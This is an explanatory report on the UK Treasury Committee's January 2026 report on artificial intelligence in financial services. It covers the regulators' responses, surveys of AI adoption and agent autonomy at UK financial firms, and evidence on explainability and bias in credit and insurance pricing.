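# The UK Treasury Committee's January 2026 report on artificial intelligence in financial services

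## What did the Treasury Committee report, and whom did it criticise?

The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) is a report by a cross-party committee of MPs on how UK banks, insurers and other financial firms use artificial intelligence (AI), and how well the authorities oversee that use. Its central finding is that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and HM Treasury have taken a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance, exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The committee made three recommendations. The FCA should publish practical guidance on how its existing rules apply to AI, including what senior managers must answer for when AI causes harm. The Bank of England and the FCA should run AI-specific stress tests, which assess how firms or markets would cope with a severe but plausible shock.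 HM Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties, a legal status for suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system.

Some summaries count the recommendations differently. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Hot off the press*, lists four because it treats the general call to do more about AI as a separate recommendation. It also says the committee wanted both the guidance and the designations by the end of 2026.

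*AI in financial services*, by another law firm, HFW, lists the risks behind the committee's recommendations. For consumers, the committee worried about credit and insurance decisions that nobody can explain, the exclusion of the most disadvantaged customers, misleading financial advice from chatbots such as ChatGPT, and more fraud. For the financial system, it worried about cyber-attacks, dependence on a small number of US technology firms, and herding, where many market participants make the same trades at the same time and amplify price moves. HFW expected people who work with AI in finance to find little surprising in this list, but to notice the criticism of the regulators.

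### What a select committee can do

Select committees are groups of MPs, members of the House of Lords, or both, that examine a subject for Parliament. The Institute for Government, a think tank, explains in *Select committees* that only backbenchers may sit on them, which excludes ministers, whips and others on the government payroll. The Commons has one committee for each government department, with up to 11 members, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The Treasury Committee examines HM Treasury and its associated public bodies, including the Bank of England and the FCA. Its chair is Dame Meg Hillier, a Labour MP.

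Select committee reports have very little legal force, and HFW points out that the Treasury Committee cannot impose legal obligations on anyone. The committee can send for people and papers, but it cannot compel ministers to attend, and the Institute for Government says it is generally accepted that committees have no real means of enforcing a summons on anyone else. Committees mostly rely on goodwill and the threat of embarrassment to get what they want.

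The government has undertaken to reply to every committee report within 60 days, though the Institute for Government notes that it often takes longer. Bodies outside government, such as the Bank of England, may reply for themselves. The committee's recommendations are public requests, which recipients must acknowledge but may reject.

The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025) lists a letter from the Bank of England about its response, dated 16 March 2026, 55 days after the January report came out. The committee published the replies together on 16 April, 86 days after the report, as a special report, which can be little more than a cover note with the reply attached. The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026), Parliament's record of the special report, gives its number as HC 1791. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*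 (2026) reports that all three authorities rejected the "wait-and-see" label.

### The three authorities

The three bodies that the committee criticised have different jobs. HM Treasury is the government's economic and finance ministry, run by ministers. Its *About us* page lists policy on banking, financial regulation and financial stability among its responsibilities. The Treasury does not supervise individual banks. It matters here mainly because it decides which suppliers become critical third parties.

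The FCA regulates conduct, meaning how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. According to its *About us*, it oversees around 42,000 businesses. If a lender misleads people about the cost of a loan, it is the FCA's job to step in.

Two parts of the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, are relevant here. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises about 1,300 firms, including banks and insurers, and checks that each one is sound, for example that a bank has set aside enough money to absorb sudden losses. The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the whole system, such as people and businesses borrowing more than they can realistically repay, and can give the PRA instructions. The Bank of England's *What is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)?* describes both roles and explains that the PRA and the FCA replaced a single regulator, the Financial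 Services Authority, in 2013, in the overhaul after the 2008 financial crisis.

Suppose that many banks buy the same AI model to decide who gets a loan. If the model rejects good customers and no one at the bank can explain why, that is a matter for the FCA. If it underestimates how many borrowers will default and leaves one bank short of money, that is a matter for the PRA. If it makes the same mistake at every bank in the same month, the FPC is also concerned. HM Treasury must designate the company that sells the model before the regulators can have direct powers over it.

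### How the inquiry ran

The committee opened its inquiry on 3 February 2025 in a tone friendly to AI. In a statement that the news service MLex carried in *Use of AI by UK banks, pensions comes under parliamentary scrutiny* (2025), Hillier called it "critically important" that the City, London's financial industry, could make the most of AI. She later wrote in *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*, an article for the newspaper City AM, that the committee wanted to find out who was using AI, what for, and what guardrails existed if a fault in an AI system led to a wider failure.

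According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Call for evidence on potential impacts of artificial intelligence*, the committee asked how the use of AI would change over the next ten years, whether finance was adopting it faster than the rest of the economy, how far it could raise productivity, and what risks it posed to financial stability. The call for evidence closed on 17 March 2025, and the committee received 84 written submissions.

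The committee then held four oral evidence sessions between May and November 2025. At the first, on 7 May, ten members questioned witnesses from the industry trade bodies UK Finance, the Association of British Insurers and the Association for Financial Markets in Europe. The transcript, *AI in financial services* (2025), contains 92 questions. During the inquiry the committee also heard from academics, regulators and the government.

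On 17 September the committee sent letters, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (Hillier, 2025), to six suppliers: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five received a list of twelve questions. Amazon Web Services received only eight, without those on auditing AI outputs, transparency, bias and AI-driven trading, which suggests that the committee's interest in it was mainly as a cloud company. The committee asked all six how they prepared for outages and what contact they had had with the Bank of England and the FCA.

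In the letters, Hillier also told five of the companies that the committee had received evidence that AI decisions lacked transparency, and that several groups had argued that AI could perpetuate discrimination in credit and insurance. She asked all six how designation as a critical third party would affect them. She also asked whether they agreed with the "technology-agnostic" approach of the Bank and the FCA, under which regulators do not usually require or prohibit particular technologies, and what they thought of a bill in the House of Lords to create a dedicated AI regulator. The committee published the replies on 9 October. Over the next five weeks, Hillier exchanged four letters with the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the minister who handles financial services.

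The committee agreed all 24 paragraphs of its Fifteenth Report of Session 2024–26 (HC 684) on 14 January 2026. The report has two publication dates. The committee released it at 12:01 am on Tuesday 20 January, according to Parliament's online record, and the press covered it that day. The formal publication date is 22 January.

### The rules that already apply

The UK has no AI-specific regulation for financial firms. According to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*, the FCA considers its existing rulebook flexible enough to cover AI. Two parts of that rulebook come up repeatedly in the argument over the report.

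One is the Consumer Duty, the FCA rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms have to communicate in terms that customers understand, offer fair value and avoid causing foreseeable harm. The FCA says in *Consumer Duty sets higher standards for financial services customers* that cancelling or switching a product should be as easy as buying it. An insurer that sells a travel policy through an app in two minutes, but makes customers go through a long chatbot conversation to cancel, would struggle to meet that standard. The Duty does not mention chatbots, but HFW points out that a firm's obligations are the same whether a person or an automated system takes the decision.

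The other is the Senior Managers Regime (in full, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime), which makes named managers personally answerable for their area of a firm. The FCA says the regime is also meant to set standards of behaviour and competence throughout a firm. If a bank's software wrongly rejected mortgage applicants for months, the regulators could ask the executive responsible for mortgages what he or she did to prevent it, and could impose a fine or a ban if those steps were not reasonable. It is much less clear how much a manager has to understand about an AI model for the steps to count as reasonable, and the committee wanted guidance on this, among other things.

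The authorities have since trimmed the regime to reduce costs and paperwork. HM Treasury set out the government's plans in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime*, and the FCA and the PRA published their final rules on 22 April 2026. Most of the FCA's first round of changes took effect two days later. They cover matters such as criminal record checks and regulatory references, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review*.

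The committee complained that the authorities had left firms to interpret the rules themselves, with "little practical clarity as to how existing rules apply" to AI. HFW suggests that the criticism of this "wait-and-see" approach is partly at odds with the views of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, which favours flexible rules that focus on outcomes, and of the International Regulatory Strategy Group, a finance industry body, which warns that prescriptive rules on AI may be out of date by the time they are written. The conflict is smaller than this suggests, because the committee did not call for an AI-specific regime, as HFW notes, and a regulator can keep flexible rules while explaining to firms how it will apply them.

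### "Not doing enough" and "not prepared"

The report's main conclusion is that the authorities are "not doing enough" to manage the risks of AI. The committee also warned of exposure to potentially serious harm. Because it described the harm as potential, it needed to show that the risks were credible and the official response inadequate, but not that AI had already caused serious damage.

Many press reports included a stronger claim, that the financial system is unprepared. This claim comes from the chair's remarks and from the press. In her statement on publication, which Burges Salmon reproduces, Hillier raised the possibility of a serious failure involving AI and said that, based on the evidence she had seen, "I do not feel confident that our financial system is prepared". She called this worrying and asked the public financial institutions to be "more proactive". Computer Weekly correctly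 attributed the view to Hillier but placed it in the report. The trade publication Investment International attributed it to the whole committee in its headline, *Treasury Select Committee warns financial system not prepared for major AI-related incident*.

Hillier's City AM article also fails to separate criticism of the authorities clearly from a prediction that the system would fail. The headline describes financial services as "not prepared", and Hillier writes that the committee concluded that the right guardrails against a major failure are not in place. That is close to what the 24 paragraphs support, since the committee did find the authorities' efforts inadequate. But the two claims are different, because firms might have taken good precautions of their own while the regulators held back. A bad enough outage could also overwhelm the banks even if the regulators did everything the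 committee asked.

The cautious wording is also preferable for a simpler reason, which is that the committee does not yet know whether the system is prepared and wants tests to find out. It asked for AI-specific stress tests because, as Hillier puts it in the same article, it is critical to understand whether firms could withstand a widespread AI outage. "I do not feel confident" describes that uncertainty accurately, while the headlines overstate what the committee knows.

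The coverage also tended to play down the committee's favourable view of AI. The MPs accepted that AI, which about three-quarters of firms in the sector already use, could bring considerable benefits. They argued for clearer guidance partly because confusion about the rules might discourage firms from adopting AI.

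## How many UK financial firms use AI, and for what?

The claim that three-quarters of UK financial firms use AI comes from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 21 November 2024, fourteen months before the committee reported. The committee's report puts the share at "some 75%". Its publicity put it at "more than 75%", and journalists repeated that figure, including Jones (2026) in *Financial services exposed to ‘serious harm’ from AI risks*. The Bank of England's write-up of the survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), gives 75%, with another 10% of firms planning to adopt AI within three years. In the 2022 survey, those figures were 58% and 14%.

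Jones presents the 75% as a share of all UK financial services firms, but it is a share of the 118 firms that responded to the 2024 survey. The Bank's summary had already used the loose phrase "75% of firms". The survey covered fewer than three in every thousand of the businesses that the FCA oversees. The slip in saying "more than" 75% is unimportant, since 75% of 118 firms means 88 or 89 of them.

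### Who answered in 2024

Nearly three-quarters of the respondents were banks, building societies or insurers, although these make up a small share of the firms in the financial sector. The sample had 50 UK banks and building societies, 18 international banks and 19 insurers. The other 31 respondents included non-bank lenders, investment firms, exchanges and payment companies.

This affects the overall figure because adoption varied so much between sectors. It was 95% among insurance firms and 94% among international banks. The samples were so small that these percentages mean one firm in each group did not use AI. Adoption was 57% among the firms that run exchanges, payments and other shared infrastructure. If a few more insurers had responded, the overall figure would have been higher.

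The 75% figure also includes every firm that uses AI, whether it has one AI system or a hundred. The median respondent had nine uses of AI, while the largest UK banks had a median of 39 and the largest international banks 49. More than half of the firms that used AI had ten uses or fewer.

### What counted as AI, and what firms did with it

The Bank and the FCA defined AI broadly, as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including computer systems that can perform tasks involving learning, decision-making or problem solving. This includes much statistical software that few people would think of as AI. Gradient boosting, which makes predictions by combining many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it, was the most common type of model, at 32% of all reported uses. An insurer that used only gradient boosting to estimate claims would have counted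 as an AI user. Transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, accounted for 10% of uses. Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, accounted for 17%.

Much of the use was in the back office. The most common purposes reported were improving internal processes (41% of firms), cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%). Operations and IT accounted for about 22% of uses, twice as many as retail banking, the next largest area. Firms expected the most growth in customer support, where a further 36% planned to use AI within three years.

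The Bank and the FCA also asked firms to rate the "materiality", or importance, of each use, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the possible effect on the firm's solvency. Firms rated 62% of uses as low and 16% as high. High ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking. These are roughly the areas that worried the committee, which had picked out insurance claims and credit assessments as core services that firms now deliver with AI.

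About 55% of uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. The Bank of England describes about a quarter of those as semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions itself but a person oversees the critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions.

### Why the government's figure is 21%

A few months later, in early 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed businesses across the economy and got a very different answer. Its *AI Adoption Research* found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate used AI, compared with an average of 16% across all sectors.

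The two surveys used quite different methods. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research Report* describes 3,500 telephone interviews between 12 February and 2 May 2025, each with the person responsible for technology at the business. The department weighted the answers to represent British businesses by size and sector. Most businesses are small, so small businesses dominate the results. The sector category is "finance and real estate", so it includes letting agencies as well as banks, and a two-person agency counts as one firm just as Barclays does.

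The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (July 2026) attributes the gap between the 21% and the 75% to firm size. Size clearly explains part of it. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of the government's findings, gives adoption rates of 36% for large businesses, 23% for mid-sized ones and 14% for the smallest. But 36% is less than half of 75%, so size can explain the whole gap only if large financial firms use AI far more than large firms elsewhere. That may well be true, since much of banking and insurance involves making predictions from data. The gap probably also reflects who responded and what they counted as AI. Firms with AI projects have more reason to answer a regulator's questionnaire about AI, and respondents to the two surveys may have had different technologies in mind. According to Aktagon, 85% of the AI users in the government survey used text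 tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and only 21% used machine learning. A manager asked about AI over the phone may not think of a credit-scoring model that has been running for years.

DSIT acknowledges that the government survey cannot detect "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without their employer's approval. The 21% figure is also becoming out of date. In December 2025, a separate Office for National Statistics survey found that 25% of firms across the economy used AI, according to the government's *AI adoption plan digital and technologies*. The Next Web reported that the share in that survey almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026.

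Which number is better depends on the question. Big banks and insurers are the relevant firms for judging whether a fault in AI could disrupt the financial system, and nearly all of the insurers and international banks in the 2024 survey used AI. The 21% figure is a better guide to how many firms need the FCA's guidance today, because most of the firms the FCA regulates are very different from big banks.

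### The October 2026 survey

The committee had to work with 2024 data. The regulators published newer figures on 26 October 2026, nine months after its report, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in a series that began in 2019. The survey was voluntary and open to all firms until 31 July (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full version with more detailed questions (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026). Because the invitation was open, the survey has no response rate in the usual sense, but 196 firms is just under half of one per cent of the businesses that the FCA oversees.

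Of those 196 firms, 86% used AI. The earlier results were 58% and 75%, but the regulators cautioned against direct comparison because both the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. Even a random sample of 118 firms would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and firms that volunteer are not a random sample. An upward trend is still believable, since the Office for National Statistics found rapid growth with a different method, but these surveys are not a reliable measure of how fast AI use grew.

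The survey shows how roughly 170 firms, many of them presumably large, use AI. The regulators described the results as evidence about the participating firms rather than a comprehensive assessment.

The mix of uses has changed a lot. Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of reported systems, according to DIGIT. The closest 2024 figure is 17%, for foundation models. The two categories aren't identical, but they overlap heavily, and the increase looks too big for a change of label to explain. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that operations and IT grew to about 31% of systems and that no other area had more than 11%.

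Wraight also reports that firms rated about 7% of their systems as high materiality, down from 16% in 2024. The number of such systems still rose, so the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled, with minor systems increasing much faster than important ones. Some of the increase will reflect the larger number of respondents.

Another reason to be cautious about percentages of systems, as opposed to firms, is that ten firms reported 43% of all the systems in the survey. If one large bank lists every coding assistant as a separate system and another lists them all as one, the national percentages change.

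### How much freedom firms give AI agents

The most quoted results of the 2026 survey concern AI agents, systems that take actions to carry out tasks with some degree of autonomy. A coding agent, for example, can edit a program, run it and fix any errors. DIGIT reports that 80% of firms had deployed agents and a further 14% planned to within twelve months. These questions were in the full version of the survey, which 105 firms answered, so 80% is about 84 firms. Even if none of the other 91 respondents had deployed agents, 43% of all respondents would have done so.

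The term "deployed agents" covers a wide range, though. The same 80% of firms reported agents that support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, where a person must approve certain actions. Only 2%, or two of the 105 firms sampled, had agents with broad autonomy, which can start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. A tool that only offers advice is an agent in a weak sense, so the 46% is probably a better measure of how many firms let AI take actions.

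Firms mostly used AI agents for office productivity and coding. About 16% used them for automated communication with customers, and 34% either did so or planned to within a year. No more than 9% used agents, or expected to within a year, for the more sensitive jobs of executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

The trading figure made headlines, including Jakubowski (2026), *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. But many respondents probably do little or no trading, and a small building society that does not plan to let an agent trade is not holding back. Among firms with trading desks, the share could be a good deal higher than 9%. Even so, some of the biggest traders, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026),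 a Chinese article that draws on Financial Times reporting.

Other surveys show how much the results depend on wording. A June 2026 report by the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reported. That is nearly 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. The two figures are compatible if the Alliance counted any amount of autonomy and the British regulators used "broad" only for the highest levels. A global survey described in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* found that more than half of financial firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21% were past the pilot stage. The 80% figure means little without the breakdown by level of autonomy.

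### How well firms understand their own AI

When the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms in 2024 how well they understood the AI technologies they used, 34% reported "complete understanding" and 46% "partial understanding". The Bank attributed the limited understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than their own.

Some 81% of the firms that used AI had at least one method for explaining what their models did. The most popular was feature importance, which ranks the inputs to a model by how much they influence its predictions. The second most popular was Shapley values, which measure each input's contribution across every combination of inputs. These methods give firms only a partial understanding of a model. A lender might learn that income weighed more heavily than employment history in a rejected application, but still not know what data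 the supplier trained the model on.

The 2026 survey asked separately about AI that firms developed themselves and AI from third parties. Wraight reports that 77% of firms claimed deep knowledge of their own AI, while 24% claimed it for third-party AI. For third-party AI, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts. Because the questions changed, these figures don't show whether understanding has improved since 2024. Third-party AI, which fewer firms claimed to know deeply, now accounts for 53% of the systems that firms rate as most important.

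Firms reported these figures about themselves to their own regulators. In 2024 the Bank published only anonymised totals, but it thanked the surveyed firms' supervisors for their help, so respondents are unlikely to have felt anonymous to their regulators. Firms therefore had some reason to overstate their command of their technology and to understate how much they leave to it. If so, the 24% is more likely to be too high than too low, and the 2% for broad autonomy is more likely to be too low. Firms may also be mistaken, because they can buy software without noticing that it contains AI. Respondents in 2024 named such "hidden" models among the risks they expected to grow most.

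DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full 2026 survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. The most common difficulty, which 54% of respondents picked, was applying their usual model checks to models bought from outside suppliers.

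## How can AI decisions on credit and insurance harm customers?

The committee's first two concerns about customers, unexplained decisions and exclusion, call for different remedies. A borrower whom a lender has wrongly refused needs to find out what went wrong, but a better explanation does not help a driver who cannot afford a premium that correctly reflects her risk.

### From application form to decision

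Suppose someone applies online for a loan. The lender takes the application form, the applicant's credit file and sometimes a record of bank transactions. Its software turns these into numbers, such as income, the share of existing credit limits in use and the months since the last missed payment. A model built from the records of earlier borrowers uses the numbers to estimate the probability that the applicant will fall behind on payments. Lenders often rescale this probability into a credit score. The lender then applies its own rules, which reflect how much risk it chooses to accept. It might lend to everyone with a probability below 5%, refer anyone between 5% and 10% to a member of staff, and refuse the rest.

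Insurers make similar predictions, but usually use them to set a price. If a model estimates that a driver has an 8% chance of making a claim in the coming year, and claims by similar drivers cost £5,000 on average, the expected claims cost is £400. The insurer adds its expenses and a profit margin to reach the premium. It may refuse to quote for a driver whose risk is too high.

Older credit models are easy to explain because each of an applicant's answers earns a fixed number of points, so the answers that lost the most points are the reasons for a refusal. Gradient boosting has no fixed points because it combines many decision trees, which make the effect of each input depend on the others. An extra £5,000 of income might matter a lot for a tenant with two credit cards and not at all for a homeowner with one. The inputs are also correlated. People on low incomes, for example, tend to have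 small credit limits and few savings, so the model can spread the effect of a low income across all three inputs. Two reasonable methods of ranking the inputs can then put different ones first.

In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the transcript of its 24 June session, three academics disagreed somewhat about how much this matters. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, said that even the people who build these systems do not fully understand how they work. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thought the idea of the black box "a little overdone", because people can understand every component of a system and still fail to predict what the components do together. Galina Andreeva, who directs the Credit Research Centre at Edinburgh, thought the new technology had amplified old risks but created no fundamentally different ones.

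Andreeva also said she knew of no large use of generative AI in credit risk. Much of the session was about chatbots that make up facts. A different problem arises with credit models, which may give an applicant's income a weight that nobody at the bank can justify.

### Do explanations help?

Wachter's preferred remedy is the counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer what would have changed the outcome. In her example, a borrower with an income of £40,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the income had been £50,000. The bank can provide this explanation without revealing the whole model. But several counterfactuals can be true at once (the same borrower might also have succeeded by paying off a credit card), and none shows whether the lender's rule was sensible.

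In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a study for the FCA, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues tested whether explanations help people spot bad decisions. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked each to accept or challenge five algorithmic decisions on invented loan applicants. Three of the decisions were wrong. Each participant received one of four types of explanation, chosen at random. The most basic listed the data available to the algorithm, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The fullest covered the data the algorithm actually used, how much each item counted, and the exact rule behind the decision.

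People with the basic explanation judged 82% of the decisions correctly, compared with about 75% for people with the fullest one. Both groups were good at noticing wrong data. For example, 92% of each group challenged a decision based on a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. The difference came from decisions where the algorithm's logic was faulty. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 purely because of past debt collection accounts. This was challenged by 77% of people with the basic explanation, but only about 59% of people with the fullest one, which showed them the rule. In another case, the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000, and 51% of the basic group challenged the decision, compared with about 31% of the other group.

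The people with the fullest explanation were nevertheless more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% against 72%). Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the lender followed it but forget to ask whether it is a good rule.

The algorithm was a simple decision tree and the applicants were fictional. A real person refused a loan knows their own finances and has more reason to argue. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that lenders can solve the problem of opacity by telling customers more. It is much less relevant to explanations for bank staff and regulators, who have the time and training to question a rule, and whose managers have to answer for the model.

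### How a model finds stand-ins

A lender can delete ethnicity, sex and disability from its data and still end up with a model that treats people differently along those lines. This can happen when the model uses a proxy, a permitted piece of data that tends to go with the deleted one. In its written evidence, *Treasury Committee* (2025), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, mentions postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, and height and driving behaviour as proxies for sex. Evidence from CPWO, an Open University research centre, adds part-time work patterns, which can count against women in credit scoring.

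AI can treat customers unfairly without anyone intending it. If a bank's past managers lent too little in one neighbourhood, or lent there only on bad terms, its records will make the neighbourhood look riskier than it is, and a model built on those records will repeat the mistake. Wachter told the committee, without giving UK figures, that AI had made redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole areas, more common because it can infer ethnicity indirectly.

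Proxies can also create disadvantaged groups that no law protects. In another of Wachter's examples, most London landlords refuse pets, so a Londoner with a dog is more likely to own a home. A model could treat dog ownership as a sign of wealth and give lower scores to people without dogs, and nobody would think to check for it.

The best UK evidence on proxies in lending comes from Kim, Andreeva and Rovatsos (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged*. They used more than 180 million bank transactions from about 100,000 people who had applied to a UK lender for small loans, typically of £500 to £1,000. The lender also recorded each applicant's sex for identity checks but did not use it in credit decisions. Kim and colleagues trained models to predict protected characteristics from summaries of each person's financial behaviour alone, and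 the predictions were highly accurate. The researchers conclude that removing sensitive data, an approach they call "fairness via unawareness", does not work with data this detailed.

This shows that the information is available to a model, but not that this lender, or any other, refused people because of it. The results for disability are also less convincing than those for sex, because the researchers had to infer who was disabled from the same bank records. They were therefore partly measuring how well some transactions predict others.

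Experts disagree about when it is unfair for a model to treat two groups differently. Andreeva pointed out that lending to equal shares of men and women is one standard of fairness, and that there are about twenty others. Wachter helped to develop a test called conditional demographic disparity, which compares outcomes for people in different groups who are otherwise similar, such as men and women who all have jobs. She said that a Dutch campaign group had used the test to uncover discrimination in student finance, and she wants bias testing to be compulsory. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2024), in *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning*, written for the FCA, also consider the test promising. However, its results depend on who counts as similar. If a bank compares only full-time workers, for example, the test won't detect that its model penalises part-time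 work.

### Biased prices and accurate prices

Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues define bias as unjustified differences between groups, so differences that can be justified don't count as bias. They cite American research in which more complex credit models disadvantaged minority borrowers, partly by inferring race and partly by measuring each person's risk more accurately. An invented example from car insurance shows why it matters to separate these two causes.

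Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers. Expected claims are £400 a year for each of 900 drivers and £1,400 for each of the other 100. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average of £500, leaving out expenses and profit. Then it buys a better model and charges each group its own expected cost. The 900 safer drivers each save £100 a year, and the 100 riskier drivers each pay £900 more. The insurer still collects £500,000 in total. Although the new prices correctly reflect risk, some of the 100 will have to give up their cars.

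Suppose that 100 of the safer drivers live in Eastfield, where most residents are from minority ethnic backgrounds. The insurer has sold few policies there before, and a couple of expensive accidents dominate its records for the area. The model therefore estimates that each Eastfield driver will cost £520, although the true cost is £400, the same as for the other safe drivers. Over a year, the insurer collects £52,000 from them and can expect to pay out £40,000.

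Better data would remove the extra £120, which is bias, but it would not help the drivers who pay £1,400. If many of those drivers also belong to an ethnic minority, the accurate part of the pricing will also produce a price gap between ethnic groups, and an outsider who sees only the prices cannot tell how much of the gap comes from bias and how much from accurate pricing.

### What the car insurance studies found

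In 2022, the consumer charity Citizens Advice drew attention to higher insurance prices in areas with a high proportion of Black and South Asian residents. In every such area it tested, quotes were at least £280 higher than in largely White areas, according to Insurance Business' *Ethnicity penalty in the insurance market*. Changing only the customer's name made no significant difference. Insurance Times reported that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the gap.

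Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* describes another investigation, which collected quotes for 6,000 addresses. The average quote for a 30-year-old teacher with a Ford Fiesta was £1,975 in Princes End, in the West Midlands, and £2,796 in nearby Great Bridge. The two areas have similar scores for accidents and crime, but Great Bridge has a larger ethnic minority population. The Association of British Insurers replied that the law bars insurers from using ethnicity in pricing, which is true but does not address proxies for ethnicity, such as address.

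Car insurance prices show a similar pattern for deprived areas. University of Bristol researchers obtained over 1,000 quotes for a 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only her address. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change* (2025) reports that drivers in more deprived areas paid 15–20% more for reasons the researchers could not link to the risk factors they examined.

None of these researchers had the insurers' claims data, but the FCA did. Its data came from insurers with 57% of the motor market, and after discarding unsuitable records, its staff studied 6.1 million policies from England and Wales. Barakov, Barrett and colleagues did not know individual customers' ethnicity, so in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* they used the census to find the share of minority ethnic residents in each neighbourhood of roughly 1,000 to 3,000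 people. They then compared premiums after adjusting for expected claims costs, the customer's age, whether the area was urban or rural, and features of the policy.

Most of the gap disappeared. In Luton, which had one of the largest remaining differences, the gap fell from almost £300 to £28, on a premium of £627. Most of the Luton gap therefore looks like the £1,400 premiums in the invented example, and at most a small part looks like Eastfield. Barakov and colleagues could not say what caused the last £28, but they suggest it could be operating costs or risks missing from the insurers' estimates.

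This is by far the strongest of the studies, but its expected claims costs came from the insurers' own models. If a model wrongly puts Eastfield's expected claims at £520, adjusting for that estimate hides the overcharge. The FCA's staff knew this and also looked at the claims that insurers actually paid, which were also generally higher in areas with more minority ethnic residents. That is reassuring, although far more of the data on paid claims was missing, and policies from those areas were under-represented. The FCA's method could therefore understate the unexplained gap, while the outside studies probably overstate it because they could not see the claims.

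The studies show that people in some areas pay much more, that the areas differ by ethnicity and deprivation, and that higher claims account for much of the ethnic gap. None of the studies separates AI from older statistical methods, so it is still unknown whether AI has widened or narrowed the gap. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2023) acknowledges that the evidence on AI and ethnic bias is mostly American, but adds that UK consumers are not immune to such bias.

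### Exclusion without any error

Insurance pools payments from many people and gives the money to the few who have bad luck. The IFoA says more accurate risk assessment could increase financial exclusion, and calls the right amount of pooling "a key societal question". Wachter compared insurance to a bet in which one side has begun to cheat, because the insurer knows everything about the customer and the customer knows nothing about the insurer. Lawrence agreed that insurance makes no sense at the extreme where each person pays for their own misfortunes.

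John Glen, a Conservative member of the committee, asked whether technology firms with a lot of data could undercut insurers that still pool risk. In the invented example, if a rival with a better model offers the 900 safer drivers cover at £400, they will leave. The first insurer then loses £90,000 a year on its remaining 100 customers, who each pay £500 and cost £1,400, so it has to raise its price or stop selling. One insurer with a better model can therefore break up a pool that all the others would have preferred to keep.

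Insurers have the data to price more finely. Fairer Finance's *Insurance industry's data driven pricing model faces public backlash* says that UK insurers use up to 400 pieces of information to price home and car insurance, including customers' email provider and the time of day they apply. The consumer group objects that most of these have no obvious link to risk. A model may still find a statistical link, but 72% of people in the group's study thought it unfair to base prices on email addresses.

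Exclusion through AI pricing is still mainly a prediction. The witnesses argued from how insurance markets work, and none gave a count of people who had lost cover. The FCA's large dataset cannot be used to count them because it consists of policies that people bought, so it omits someone who saw a quote of £2,796 and gave up the car. Andreeva thought the Consumer Duty offered some protection but accepted that financial exclusion remains a big problem. Lawrence doubted that regulators could monitor insurers without access to the same data.

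### The case that AI widens access

Finer pricing also lets some people afford insurance for the first time, like the person in the invented example who could pay £400 but not £500. Lawrence mentioned devices that record how people drive, which help careful young drivers get better deals than their age alone would allow. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, listed better personalised products first among AI's benefits.

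In lending, people with thin credit files, such as recent migrants and young adults, have the most to gain. Conventional credit scores penalise them because there is little evidence of whether they would repay. The lender that supplied Kim and colleagues' data uses applicants' bank transactions to check whether they can afford a loan, and does not need a credit score. Andreeva told the committee that this kind of alternative data was "the way to go" for customers whom lenders serve badly.

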